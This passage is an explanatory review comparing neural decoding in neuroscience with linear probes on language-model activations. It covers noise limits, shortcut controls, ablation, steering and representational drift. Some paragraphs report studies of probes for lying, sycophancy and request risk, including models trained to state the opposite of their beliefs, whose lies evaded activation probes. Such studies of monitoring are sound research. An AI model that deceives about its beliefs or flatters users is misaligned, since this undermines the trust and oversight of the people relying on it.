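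Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, built a microscope with 16 laser beams and recorded between 1,031 and 2,191 neurons in each of five mice as they viewed stripes tilted 30° to one side or the other. They reported that the information levelled off at about 1,000 neurons. However, their fitted curve reaches only about two thirds of its maximum at that point and would take about 10,000 neurons to reach 95%, so their result is closer to the estimate of tens of thousands than the figure of 1,000 suggests.

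Rumyantsev and colleagues also found that the largest pattern of shared noise, about ten times as strong as any other, was almost perpendicular to the signal and reduced precision very little. The third-largest pattern was the main source of the limit. The total amount of noise in a population is therefore a poor predictor of how precisely one can read the signal.

However, according to Janelia Research Campus' *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (2021), Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues recorded up to 50,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex and could distinguish patterns rotated by as little as 0.3° from the neurons' activity, about 100 times finer than mice manage in behavioural tests. Pachitariu suspects that other studies found a closer match with behaviour because they recorded fewer neurons. Rumyantsev and colleagues had estimated from their recordings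 that mice could just distinguish tilts of 2.4° to either side, close to the 2.3° predicted from behavioural studies, though they thought the close match was probably a coincidence.

Moosavi and colleagues reanalysed recordings from Stringer's group of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice. The patterns were at angles between 43° and 47°, and the task was to tell those above 45° from the rest. Instead of fitting the saturation formula, they measured how the noise in each direction grew with the number of neurons and how closely that direction matched the signal. Strong noise overlapped with the signal, but too little to cap the information. In one mouse, they estimated that information grows without limit, roughly as the number of neurons to the power 0.52.

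They make two criticisms of the earlier reports. Rumyantsev and colleagues reduced the activity to five dimensions before measuring information, and the same method produced a false ceiling in simulated data that had none. A saturating curve can also fit a finite recording very well even if information keeps growing beyond the recorded neurons, which weakens the extrapolation by Kafashan and colleagues as well. These are good reasons to doubt the earlier ceilings, but the claim of unlimited growth is also an extrapolation. It assumes that patterns measured in at most about 20,000 neurons continue in larger populations.

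The dispute matters less for someone who only wants to build a decoder. If information grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.52, halving the error takes about 15 times as many neurons, compared with four times as many if the noise were independent. Both sides accept that the eye supplies only a finite amount of information about the stimulus.

### What counts as noise in a language model

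A language model that processes the same text twice computes the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Randomness normally enters only when the system picks the next token. If Σ described the variation between repeated runs, it would be almost zero and Fisher information would be extremely large. That result would be correct but useless, because a probe has to work on more than one text.

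Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke define noise as whatever varies between repetitions of the same stimulus. They note that this variation may be entirely deterministic, for example when unrelated activity interferes with the response. The definition also applies to language models if a repetition means a new text with the same value of the quantity. For example, fifty lines with 42 characters each will produce different activations if their words differ. This nuisance variability is probably why Gurnee and colleagues had a typical error of five characters when they decoded character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

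Σ then depends on the researcher's choice of texts. Short trivia questions in one style give a small Σ and make a confidence probe look precise, while a mixture of trivia, code and medical advice gives a larger Σ. A probe's error therefore depends on both the model and the texts, and it means little without a description of the texts.

Nuisance variability also often affects other parts of the activation, which a decoder can use to correct for it. Suppose differences in formality between texts shift the activation exactly as a change in confidence would, typically by 0.2. If nothing else in the activation reflects formality, then ε = 0.04, and no linear probe can have a typical error below 0.2, whether the activation has 4,000 entries or 40,000. But the model probably represents formality in other directions too, and a probe can then use them to subtract its effect, just as the decoder in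 the earlier table used a unit that didn't respond to the quantity.

Ambiguous text limits how accurately any probe can estimate the actual risk of a request. A novelist and a poisoner might type the same question about a toxin. The activations will be identical, so a probe can't tell which request is dangerous. This ambiguity doesn't limit how accurately a probe can read the model's own estimate of the risk, which would be the same in both cases.

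Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, instead assume that activations are weakly noisy, which lets them apply Fisher information to networks that sort inputs into categories. They show that optimal training stretches the representation near the boundaries between categories and compresses it elsewhere, so Fisher information is highest near a boundary. They illustrate this with small networks, including one trained on handwritten digits. If training a language model to refuse harmful requests has a similar effect, a risk probe might be precise near the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests but poor at separating bad requests from much worse ones, which would make it better suited to raising an alarm than to estimating the degree of risk.

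### Measuring nuisance variability with regression capacity

Linear Fisher information summarises noise by its covariance and applies to small changes around one value. Nuisance variability can have a shape that covariance does not fully describe, such as a separate cluster of activations for each topic. The regression capacity of Slatton and colleagues requires no assumption about this shape when applied to recorded data.

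The researcher picks P values of the quantity and collects many activations for each. The activations for one value y form a cloud. A linear readout succeeds if every point x in every cloud satisfies

|w · x − y| ≤ tolerance

so that the readings for each cloud stay within a band around the correct value. The next step is to project all the clouds onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions and check whether any readout still succeeds. The critical dimension is the smallest number of dimensions at which one exists at least half the time. Regression capacity is P divided by the critical dimension. For example, five values with a critical dimension of 20 have a capacity of 0.25.

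With zero tolerance, the readout must satisfy one equation for each value, because it must return y at the centre of the cloud, and one more for each direction in which the cloud extends, because the reading must not change along it. For P unrelated clouds with D dimensions each, the critical dimension is therefore P(D + 1). For five clouds, this is 5 if they are single points, 20 if they are three-dimensional and 55 if they are ten-dimensional.

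The radius of the clouds matters only when there is some tolerance, because the reading may then change slightly along directions in which a cloud is narrow. For spherical clouds, Slatton and colleagues show that the effect depends on the radius relative to the distance of the clouds' centres from the origin, so doubling every activation changes nothing. Clouds that extend in similar directions behave like smaller clouds. Text length would therefore interfere less with a confidence probe if it shifted activations in the same direction at every confidence level than if the direction changed with the level.

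In the macaque recordings, Slatton and colleagues divided the range of an object's size, horizontal position or vertical position into five intervals with 15 images each, and let everything else about the images vary freely. These quantities were harder to read from the raw pixels than from either brain area, even though the pixels have no neural noise and contain all the information that the monkeys' eyes received from the image. Similarly, in a language model, nuisance variability alone can make a quantity hard to read.

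The measure has two weaknesses for this purpose. First, it tests whether some readout fits the recorded points, not whether that readout works on new ones. 75 images can almost always be fitted exactly in 75 dimensions, so the number of texts would have to be much larger than the critical dimension for the result to be informative. Second, every point must fall within the band, so a few wrongly labelled texts could raise the critical dimension considerably.

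### Which remedies carry over

Recording more neurons has no close counterpart in a language model, because the researcher already has every entry of the activation. Reading several layers at once, as Cunningham and colleagues did, can help if an earlier layer keeps information that a later one loses. But all the layers process the same text, so they probably share many errors.

Ten runs of one prompt give the same reading ten times, so averaging repeated trials doesn't carry over directly either. The nearest equivalent is averaging readings over several paraphrases of the prompt. Suppose differences in wording add a variance of 0.03 to a probe's error and the topic adds 0.01. The typical error is 0.20 with one wording and 0.13 with four, but it can't fall below 0.10 however many are used, because every paraphrase has the same topic. The topic limits precision here as ε does in the saturation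 formula. Averaging over tokens has a similar limit.

Averaging over paraphrases also assumes that the quantity stays the same when the wording changes. This is reasonable for the harm a request could cause but doubtful for confidence, because a model may really be more confident with one wording than another. The average would then describe the model's confidence about the question in general, not about the prompt the user wrote.

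Of the methods from neuroscience, modelling the noise covariance Σ carries over best to language models. A simple probe points from the average activation at low values to the average at high values and ignores Σ. Weights proportional to Σ⁻¹f′ also subtract nuisance variability that shows up in other directions, and ordinary regression learns to do this from the data. In mice, Rumyantsev and colleagues found that decoders that ignored correlations between neurons did nearly as well as the best linear decoder, because the limiting noise lay along the signal direction, where no decoder can subtract it. Modelling the covariance could help more in a language model if most nuisance variability also shows up outside the signal direction.

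The covariance is also easier to estimate in language models than in recorded neurons. Rumyantsev and colleagues had at most 332 trials per stimulus for more than 1,000 neurons, and shuffled data showed that chance alone could produce about half of the variance in the measured correlations. A researcher can run tens of thousands of texts through a language model. Estimating the covariance still takes many texts, since an activation with 4,000 entries has about 8 million distinct variances and covariances, and Σ has no inverse if there are fewer texts than activation entries. Ridge regression works even then, because its penalty amounts to adding a constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix.

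The main danger is that the noise covariance changes with the texts. Suppose one direction in the activations rises with confidence, with a slope of 1, while another reflects only the length of the text. The noise in each has a variance of 4, and the two are correlated at 0.9 in the training texts. A probe that subtracts 0.9 times the second reading from the first reduces the typical error from 2.0 to 0.87. If the correlation disappears in new texts, the probe's error rises to 2.7, which is worse than using the first direction alone. The training texts therefore need to be at least as varied as the texts people will use the probe on.

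## Checking that the decoded number is the model's own estimate

A probe can predict a quantity accurately on new data even if the model never estimated it, because the label is often correlated with something simpler. For example, hard questions may be longer than easy ones, or harmful requests may come from a different data set than harmless ones. Activations reflect length and style as well as meaning, so the probe may be using those to predict the label.

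The probe may also do part of the calculation itself. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, studied small networks that track how deeply brackets are nested. The depth is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. A linear probe can therefore read the depth from any activations that contain both counts, even if the network never subtracts one from the other.

The label may also describe the world rather than the model's own estimate. When a model has high confidence in a wrong answer, a good correctness probe should read low and a good confidence probe should read high. The two probes agree on questions where the model's confidence matches its accuracy, so ordinary test data may not show which one a researcher has built.

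### A difficulty probe that reads question length

A probe trained to predict whether a model will answer correctly may learn only to distinguish short questions from long ones.

| Questions | Number | Answered correctly | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 80 | 0.8 |
| Long | 100 | 40 | 0.4 |

The probe is perfectly calibrated on these questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. But among short questions alone its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives all of them the same reading. If someone pads the short questions with irrelevant detail and the model still gets 80% of them right, the probe will return 0.4.

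In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared real probes with this kind of shortcut. To predict success on maths questions, they trained linear probes on activations from just before the answer, one predictor on the question's word frequencies, and another on its length alone. The table shows AUROC. In the majority rows, success means that the most common of five answers was right.

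| Model and measure of success | Linear probe | Word frequencies | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, majority of five | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, one answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with high reasoning effort, majority of five | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

In the first row, question length predicted success better than the probe. In the other rows, the probe clearly captured information beyond length. Length can be an even stronger baseline for finding errors in a model's reasoning. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two kinds of probe scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs.

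Lugoloobi and colleagues also show how much the choice of label matters. For one set of competition problems, they had both the difficulty for secondary school students and each model's own success rate. They scored linear probes on how well their ranking of the problems matched the true ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.87 for the students' difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate. The more accurate probe would be the wrong choice for predicting whether the model will succeed. As GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, the difficulty the probe predicted for the model agreed less with the difficulty for students.

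### Controls that need no intervention

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check on the power of the probe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). The researcher gives every word a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs, and trains the same kind of probe on these labels. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

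A probe that scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its success may come from memorising words. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the model's weights were random, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

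Random labels break the link with length as well as the link with difficulty, so the length-reading probe above would do much better on the real labels than on random ones and would have high selectivity. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the property.

A better control preserves the suspected shortcut and randomises everything else. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one for probes that predict success from activations at different positions in a model's reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe might predict success from position alone. The control shuffles labels among activations at the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. The real probes outperformed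 the control probes by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For the difficulty probe, the same control would shuffle labels among questions of similar length. The length-reading probe would then score 0.71 on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity would be zero.

Text-only baselines test for many shortcuts at once. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains classifiers on single words, pairs of neighbouring words and short character sequences, and also tries character count alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts only a probe's improvement over the strongest baseline as evidence of information inside the model. This improvement can be small. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering or overly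 agreeable responses beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC in Gemma-3-12B and by 0.03 to 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The size of a probe's improvement over a word-count baseline doesn't show whether the model has its own estimate. The improvement could be small because the model bases its estimate on the same words, or large just because activations describe the topic of a text much better than word counts do.

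Testing a probe on unfamiliar domains makes topic less useful as a shortcut. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) trains probes for the difficulty of planning problems and leaves out every problem from one task at a time, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising the task. It also removes from the activations whatever can be predicted from surface features, such as the number of actions, and trains a probe on what remains. Researchers can test for reliance on format in the same way, by training a confidence probe on multiple-choice questions and checking that it also works on open ones. If it doesn't, the researcher should check whether it still ranks answers well, because a shift in all the readings is easy to correct.

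The most direct check for belief uses cases where belief and truth differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a truth probe trained only on truthful answers can't distinguish the correct answer from the answer the model is about to give, because the two are always the same in its training data. The paper recommends training on deceptive contexts too. Popular misconceptions could serve the same purpose for confidence. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all of fifty attempts, a correctness probe should return a low value and a confidence probe should return a high one.

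Existing probes do poorly on tests of this kind. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, using their written reasoning to verify those beliefs. Activation probes that could detect lies told on instruction were much less accurate on these models. A judge that read the written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the verification favoured beliefs that appear there. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it.

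### A perfect probe for reasoning mode

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* that even perfect probe accuracy can be uninformative. They gave the open-weight model Qwen3-14B 750 tasks, split equally between deductive (applying rules), inductive (generalising from patterns) and abductive (giving the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe on the last token of the prompt identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

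But the deductive tasks came from LogiQA, the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge and the abductive ones from αNLI, so a probe that recognised the benchmark would get the same score. The abductive tasks also had two answer options, while the others had four. Accuracy stayed almost perfect without the abductive tasks, so the number of options was not the only clue.

Sahoo and colleagues then predicted each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a probe on what was left. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that the separation came entirely from format.

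That conclusion is too strong, because the benchmark and the type of reasoning are the same label in this data. Subtracting each benchmark's average makes the three groups' averages almost equal, which leaves a logistic regression with almost nothing to learn from. Accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model represented three types of reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that the method may remove real signal and suggest subtracting only the effects of the number of options and the length.

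They also tried steering the model from one type of reasoning towards another on up to 15 tasks it had got wrong. The model then solved 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% when they steered it equally hard in random directions. The p-value was 0.286, which corresponds to 5 of the 20 random directions doing at least as well. A test on so few tasks can't rule out a moderate effect.

The study shows that the perfect score was not evidence that the model has separate types of reasoning, but it doesn't rule them out. Testing for them would require tasks that have the same format and vocabulary and differ only in the reasoning they need. A risk probe trained on harmful requests from one collection and harmless requests from another has the same flaw, because the two collections can also differ in format and vocabulary.

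### Ablation and retraining

To test whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers can remove something from the activations and measure how much worse the model performs. This is called ablation. The simplest version deletes the part of the activation h that lies along the probe's direction w, where w has length 1:

h′ = h − (h · w)w

Jiang shows that ablating the direction a probe reads often leaves the quantity in place. Suppose a network stores a value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablation gives (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second copy. Performance collapses if the rest of the network uses the first copy and doesn't change if it uses the second, so neither outcome shows whether the network needs y.

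To fix this, the researcher retrains the probe on the altered activations. If the new probe succeeds, the researcher deletes its direction as well, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing. The researcher then deletes all these directions together while the model runs, and compares the damage with the damage from deleting a random subspace of the same size.

Jiang tried this on small networks with five architectures. One task was to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contained an odd number of ones so far, and another was to track a sequence of reorderings. Deleting one direction reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole subspace removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while deleting random subspaces removed at most 3.9%. The networks therefore depended heavily on information that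 had seemed irrelevant when only one direction was deleted.

The result also depends on the layer. When Pythia-160M tracked nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7. Even a full ablation can leave behind information that linear probes can't read. It may also remove other information that shares the same directions, so a drop in performance could have another cause.

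### Substitution and steering

Substitution makes a more specific prediction than ablation. To change a quantity from a to b, the researcher replaces one average activation with another:

h′ = h − (average for a) + (average for b)

If the model uses the quantity, it should behave as if the value were b. A general drop in performance isn't enough to show this. Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku passed this test, because the model broke lines where the substituted count required it. For difficulty, a researcher could substitute in the average activations from hard questions and see whether the model expresses more doubt. But if the hard questions are also longer, the substitution changes length too, so the averages should come from questions matched for length, topic and format.

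Researchers can also copy activations from one run or model into another. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did this to find out why models fail to use information that probes can read. Linear probes could distinguish German texts written by people from texts written by AI, as could classifiers given only the words. The models' own answers did not distinguish them, and often ranked them the wrong way round. Training the models as assistants made the answers worse on average. In two models with saved copies from each stage of training, Laubrock swapped activations between copies. From the middle layers on, swapping activations at the tokens after the text transferred the change in the answers, but swapping them at the text did not. This suggests that the training mainly changed how the models turned the information into an answer. The probes classified the texts accurately but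 were a poor guide to the judgements the models gave.

Researchers usually steer at several strengths. If the steering vector controls a graded quantity, the output should change gradually in the expected direction. They also need to compare the vector with random vectors of the same length, because adding any large enough vector disrupts a model. When Sahoo and colleagues added two steering vectors at once, the outputs always became incoherent, and pairs of random vectors had the same effect.

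Successful steering shows that changing the activations can alter the output, but not that the model normally relies on that route. Jiang cites earlier work by Makelov and colleagues in which an intervention changed the output as expected by activating a normally dormant pathway.

### Steering along a curve in Llama 3.1

Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line in Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", with answers that were days of the week, months, letters or ages. They recorded the residual stream in layer 28, a late layer, at the last token of each question.

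They fitted the curve in three steps:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
2. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards Wednesday.
3. Draw a smooth spline through the averages, closed into a loop for days and months and open for letters and ages.

They fitted a second curve to the model's outputs, using the average probabilities it gave each possible answer. For days of the week, the outputs also form a loop, because the model puts most probability on one day and most of the rest on its neighbours. Distances along the two curves matched closely, with correlations of 0.99 for days, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the output curve less well, with correlations from 0.36 for ages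 to 0.89 for days.

Next, the researchers steered the model from one answer to another in 50 steps, either along the activation curve or along a straight line. On the curve, the probability moved through the answers in order, for example from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between answers that are not neighbours, and some of it went to unrelated words. To measure this, they took the distance from each output p to the nearest point q on the output curve:

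distance = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

This is zero when the two distributions are identical. The table gives the sum over the 50 steps, averaged over prompts and pairs of answers.

| Answers | Along the curve | Along the straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair. The researchers replaced the whole activation for the straight line, including everything specific to the prompt, but only the 64 dimensions for the curve. This difference may explain some of the curve's advantage.

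A test in the opposite direction avoids the problem. The researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. For days, the path they found matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the match was weaker, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24. This result and the earlier steering of the inferred mean in Llama-3.2 are good evidence that the curves affect what models write.

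But the quantity in these tasks was always the answer itself, and a late layer is close to the output. Confidence usually affects an answer indirectly, and the study didn't test quantities of that kind. The closest experiment used Llama 3.1 70B, which became less certain when adding larger numbers of days. The averages formed a stack of circles, with more uncertain answers on the circles for larger numbers. The researchers steered around the circles but didn't test whether moving from one to another changes the model's certainty.

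### What a failed intervention shows

Neuroscientists also find it difficult to show that the brain uses the information they decode. Glaser and colleagues note that the motor cortex could send a copy of a movement command to the somatosensory cortex before the movement starts. A decoder could then predict the movement from an area that doesn't cause it. Some statistical methods come closer to measuring use. *MINT*, a software toolbox, estimates how much of the information in a recording is about both the stimulus and the animal's choice. But these estimates still rely on correlations, so researchers also stimulate or silence neurons.

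Experiments on the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) of the monkey brain show how hard it is to interpret the results of interventions. Neurons in LIP build up activity as evidence for a choice accumulates, and stimulating them slightly biases the choice. Yet in two studies, silencing the area had little or no effect. Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation*, silenced a larger part of LIP on one side of the brain in four monkeys. At first, the monkeys less often chose the target on the side opposite the silenced area. This bias faded within a few hundred trials, although the neurons were still silent, and in three of the monkeys it was weaker in later sessions. Other parts of the brain had evidently compensated. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that an area may have a causal role even if silencing it has no effect.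 They also cite evidence that when silencing does have an effect, the silenced area may not be responsible, since the effects can spread to other areas.

A language model with fixed weights doesn't learn to compensate over hundreds of trials, but an intervention can fail for similar reasons. A second copy of the quantity may remain in other directions. Later layers may recover it from earlier tokens, or may have received it from a layer before the intervention. The intervention may be too weak, or may produce activations that don't normally occur in the model. The test may also lack borderline cases, where a different estimate would change the answer.

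A failure therefore shows only that this change, at this layer and strength, had no detectable effect on these outputs. It is stronger evidence if a retrained probe can no longer read the quantity, the same method works on a quantity the model is known to use, and the test has enough cases to detect a modest effect. An experiment on one of Jiang's small networks came close to this standard. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe for odd or even to 51.4% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still solved the task. The network evidently didn't need a linearly readable form of the answer at that layer, though it could still have used a nonlinear one.

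## Drift in neural codes and how decoders are kept working

Even a well-tested decoder stops working if the code it reads changes. A language model's code stays the same as long as its weights do. In many brain areas, though, the way a population of neurons encodes a quantity changes over days and weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Neuroscientists call this representational drift. They have measured how quickly it makes an unchanged decoder fail and have developed several ways to keep decoders working, some of which might also help with probes when a developer updates a model.

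### A changing code for a familiar maze

The best-known example comes from a 2017 study by Driscoll and colleagues. They trained mice for four to eight weeks to run through a virtual T-shaped maze, where a pattern on the walls indicated whether to turn left or right at the end. Once the mice were performing steadily, the researchers spent about a month imaging several hundred neurons in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in guiding movement.

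On any one day, each neuron tended to be active at a particular place in the maze. Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, recount that 60% of the neurons with strong location tuning changed it within two weeks, and 80% within 30 days. Some neurons changed their preferred location, while others lost or gained one. Even so, there were neurons covering every part of the maze each day. The review *Multiple Approaches to the Investigation of Cell Assembly in Memory Research* adds that the population's overall activity had similar statistical properties from day to day.

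### Decoders for one day and for many days

Rule and colleagues used these recordings to test whether a fixed decoder could still work. They first fitted separate linear regressions for each day. The table gives the average error on held-out data from the same day, with the error expected by chance.

| Quantity | Mean absolute error | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the 4.5-metre maze | 47.2 cm | about 150 cm |
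| Speed | 9.6 cm/s | 20 to 25 cm/s |
| Direction of view | 13.8° | 20° to 30° |

About ten well-chosen neurons were enough for a good reading on a given day, but the best ones kept changing. In every mouse, at most 1% of neurons stayed among the most useful 10% throughout, so choosing a few reliable cells at the start would not have solved the problem of drift.

When the researchers tested a decoder on other days, its error grew with the gap in time. A different fixed decoder might still work across days, because the neurons carry overlapping information and many sets of weights work about equally well on any one day. To look for one, Rule and colleagues pooled seven to ten sessions from each mouse and fitted a single decoder to all of them. It recovered the quantities fairly well, though significantly less accurately than a new decoder fitted to each day.

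The pooled decoder did much better on the real recordings than on simulated ones in which the code drifted randomly at a matching rate, so real drift has some structure. When the researchers confined the simulated drift to 14 to 26 dimensions, around 20% of the total, the simulation came close to the real result in three of the four mice.

How much drift harms a decoder depends on the drift's direction. If average activity changes by Δ, the output of a linear decoder with weights w changes by w · Δ. A decoder that adds the activity of two neurons is unaffected if one rises by 2 and the other falls by 2, but its output changes by 2 if only one of them rises by 2. Rule and colleagues measured how closely the drift lined up with the directions in which activity changes as the mouse moves through the maze. Their score is 0 for a random direction and 1 for drift entirely along the strongest of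 these directions. It averaged 0.15, while random drift would rarely have exceeded about 0.07. The score for trial-to-trial noise was 0.36. Drift therefore lines up more with this noise than with the activity changes that accompany movement, but the researchers expect any fixed decoder to fail eventually because enough of the drift lies along the movement-related directions.

The pooled decoder also had an advantage that no decoder in practical use has, because the researchers fitted it to data from every day on which they tested it. Many sets of weights would have worked well on the first day, but nobody could have known then which ones would keep working.

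### How much the weights have to change

If no fixed decoder lasts, the next thing to measure is how quickly the weights must change. Rule and colleagues fitted a decoder w_d for each day d, with a penalty on the change from one session to the next:

minimise (1 − λ) Σ_d (squared error on day d) + λ Σ_d |w_{d+1} − w_d|²

With λ = 0, each day gets its own best decoder, and as λ approaches 1, the result approaches the pooled decoder. Accuracy improved quickly once the weights could change a little, and changes of about 12% to 25% per session were enough to match the single-day decoders.

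This calculation uses all the days at once, so it doesn't provide a way to update a decoder as new data arrive. For that, the researchers used the least-mean-squares rule. At each moment the decoder makes an estimate from the activity z, compares it with the true value and adjusts its weights:

new w = w + η × (truth − w · z) × z

Each weight changes by the learning rate η times the error times the activity of its neuron. For example, weights of 2 and 1 with activities of 1 and 3 give an estimate of 5. If the true value is 6 and η is 0.01, the weights become 2.01 and 1.03, and the same activities now give an estimate of 5.1. A larger η lets the weights track drift faster but also makes them more sensitive to noise.

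In one mouse with 144 neurons, the researchers trained a decoder on the first two sessions and then let the rule update it about five times a second. With η = 0.0004, its average position error was 47 cm, within 3% of the pooled decoder's, while a decoder without updates got steadily worse. The weights changed by about 10% per day. Doing as well on the randomly drifting simulation would have required them to change by 93% per day. When the researchers combined 1,238 neurons from different mice, the change needed for the target accuracy levelled off below 4% per day, which suggests that a neuron with thousands of inputs could track the drift easily.

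The rule needs the true position at every update. Rule and colleagues hypothesize that the brain could get error signals by comparing one circuit's predictions with another's activity. An engineer who had the true value at every moment would have little use for a decoder, so methods that adapt without the true value are more useful.

### Following drift without labels

Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, show that adapting a decoder without labels is easier when neurons change suddenly. In the parietal recordings, one neuron shifted its preferred location a little each day, while another jumped from one stable location to a new one. Both kinds of change eventually scramble the code, but sudden changes are easier to detect. If 10 of 100 neurons jump, they stand out because the other 90 remain consistent with one another, whereas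 if all 100 shift by a few degrees, each change is easy to mistake for noise.

Their adaptive decoder starts with known tuning curves and then sees only neural activity. Each day it picks the tuning parameters θ that best explain both the new activity and yesterday's estimates:

θ today = the θ that maximises log p(activity today | θ) + Σᵢ log p(θᵢ | estimate of θᵢ yesterday)

In their simulation, each neuron prefers one direction. The first term depends on how strongly pairs of neurons are correlated, since neurons with similar preferences tend to be active together. Activity alone doesn't determine the overall orientation, as with the head-direction ring, so the second term fixes it by tying each neuron to its own history. For sudden drift, the decoder first identifies which neurons have kept their tuning, then uses them to locate the rest.

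The adaptive decoder stayed accurate long after a fixed one had fallen to chance. Its errors still built up, because each day's estimate starts from the previous day's. Larger populations delayed this buildup, partly because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. Doubling the population from 100 to 200 neurons raises the number of pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. For the same population size and drift rate, sudden drift was always easier to follow.

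Micou and O'Leary then estimated from real recordings that 73.6% of the drift in the parietal cortex was sudden, compared with 57.8% in the mouse visual cortex, where drift is slower. They had predicted that sudden changes would make up more of the drift in fast-drifting areas, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.127), and the two experiments used different tasks. They call the comparison preliminary. The decoder's results come from simulated neurons whose tuning and noise matched its assumptions, so they show the best such a method could do.

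### Changes in excitability and changes in input

Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that changes in excitability, the ease with which a neuron fires, could be enough to cause drift, which researchers often attribute to changes in the connections between neurons. In their model, neurons with similar preferences inhibit one another. When one neuron becomes less excitable, it inhibits its neighbours less, so they begin to respond to stimuli that it used to represent, and their preferred stimuli shift towards its own. The connections stay the same, and a readout with the right fixed weights still works.

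In Haimerl and Machens's simulated network of 2,592 neurons, a decoder fitted on one day did much worse on later days, as happens in real recordings. A decoder fitted across many days recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the usual test of fitting on one day and testing on later ones can miss a stable readout. In the model, drift comes from changes in neurons' excitability, which can move a neuron's preferred angle only so far, whereas changes in connections could eventually move it anywhere. Haimerl and Machens cite motor cortex recordings in which the shifts stayed within 90°. However, they designed the network to compensate for lost activity, so it shows that excitability could cause this kind of drift but not how much of the drift in real brains it explains.

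Sometimes only the baseline changes. In *Representations in human primary visual cortex drift over time*, Roth and Merriam (2023) analysed brain scans from eight people who viewed thousands of photographs over a year. They modelled the response of each small volume of visual cortex in one session and used the model to predict its responses in other sessions. R² fell as the gap between sessions grew, but the correlation between predicted and actual responses did not. Subtracting each volume's average response in each session removed the decline in R². This showed that the baselines had drifted while the differences between responses to different images remained stable. The baselines may have drifted because people became less aroused as they got used to the scanner.

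Other apparent drift may come from changes in the input. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the gaze of 14 adults who saw some of the same photographs in six sessions over two to four weeks. Their gaze became more concentrated and shifted gradually to different parts of the images. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each image that people had looked at less and passed the result through an artificial vision network with fixed weights. The further apart two sessions were, the more the network's activations differed, in all four of its main stages.

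The effect was small: the gap between sessions explained only about 0.1% of the variance in how much gaze patterns differed. Yuan and colleagues also did not record from neurons. But the network's code could not have changed, so the experiment shows that a change in input can look like drift. Studies of mice watching films often omit gaze or report only its average. A probe on an unchanged language model could likewise seem to drift if users gradually changed what they asked.

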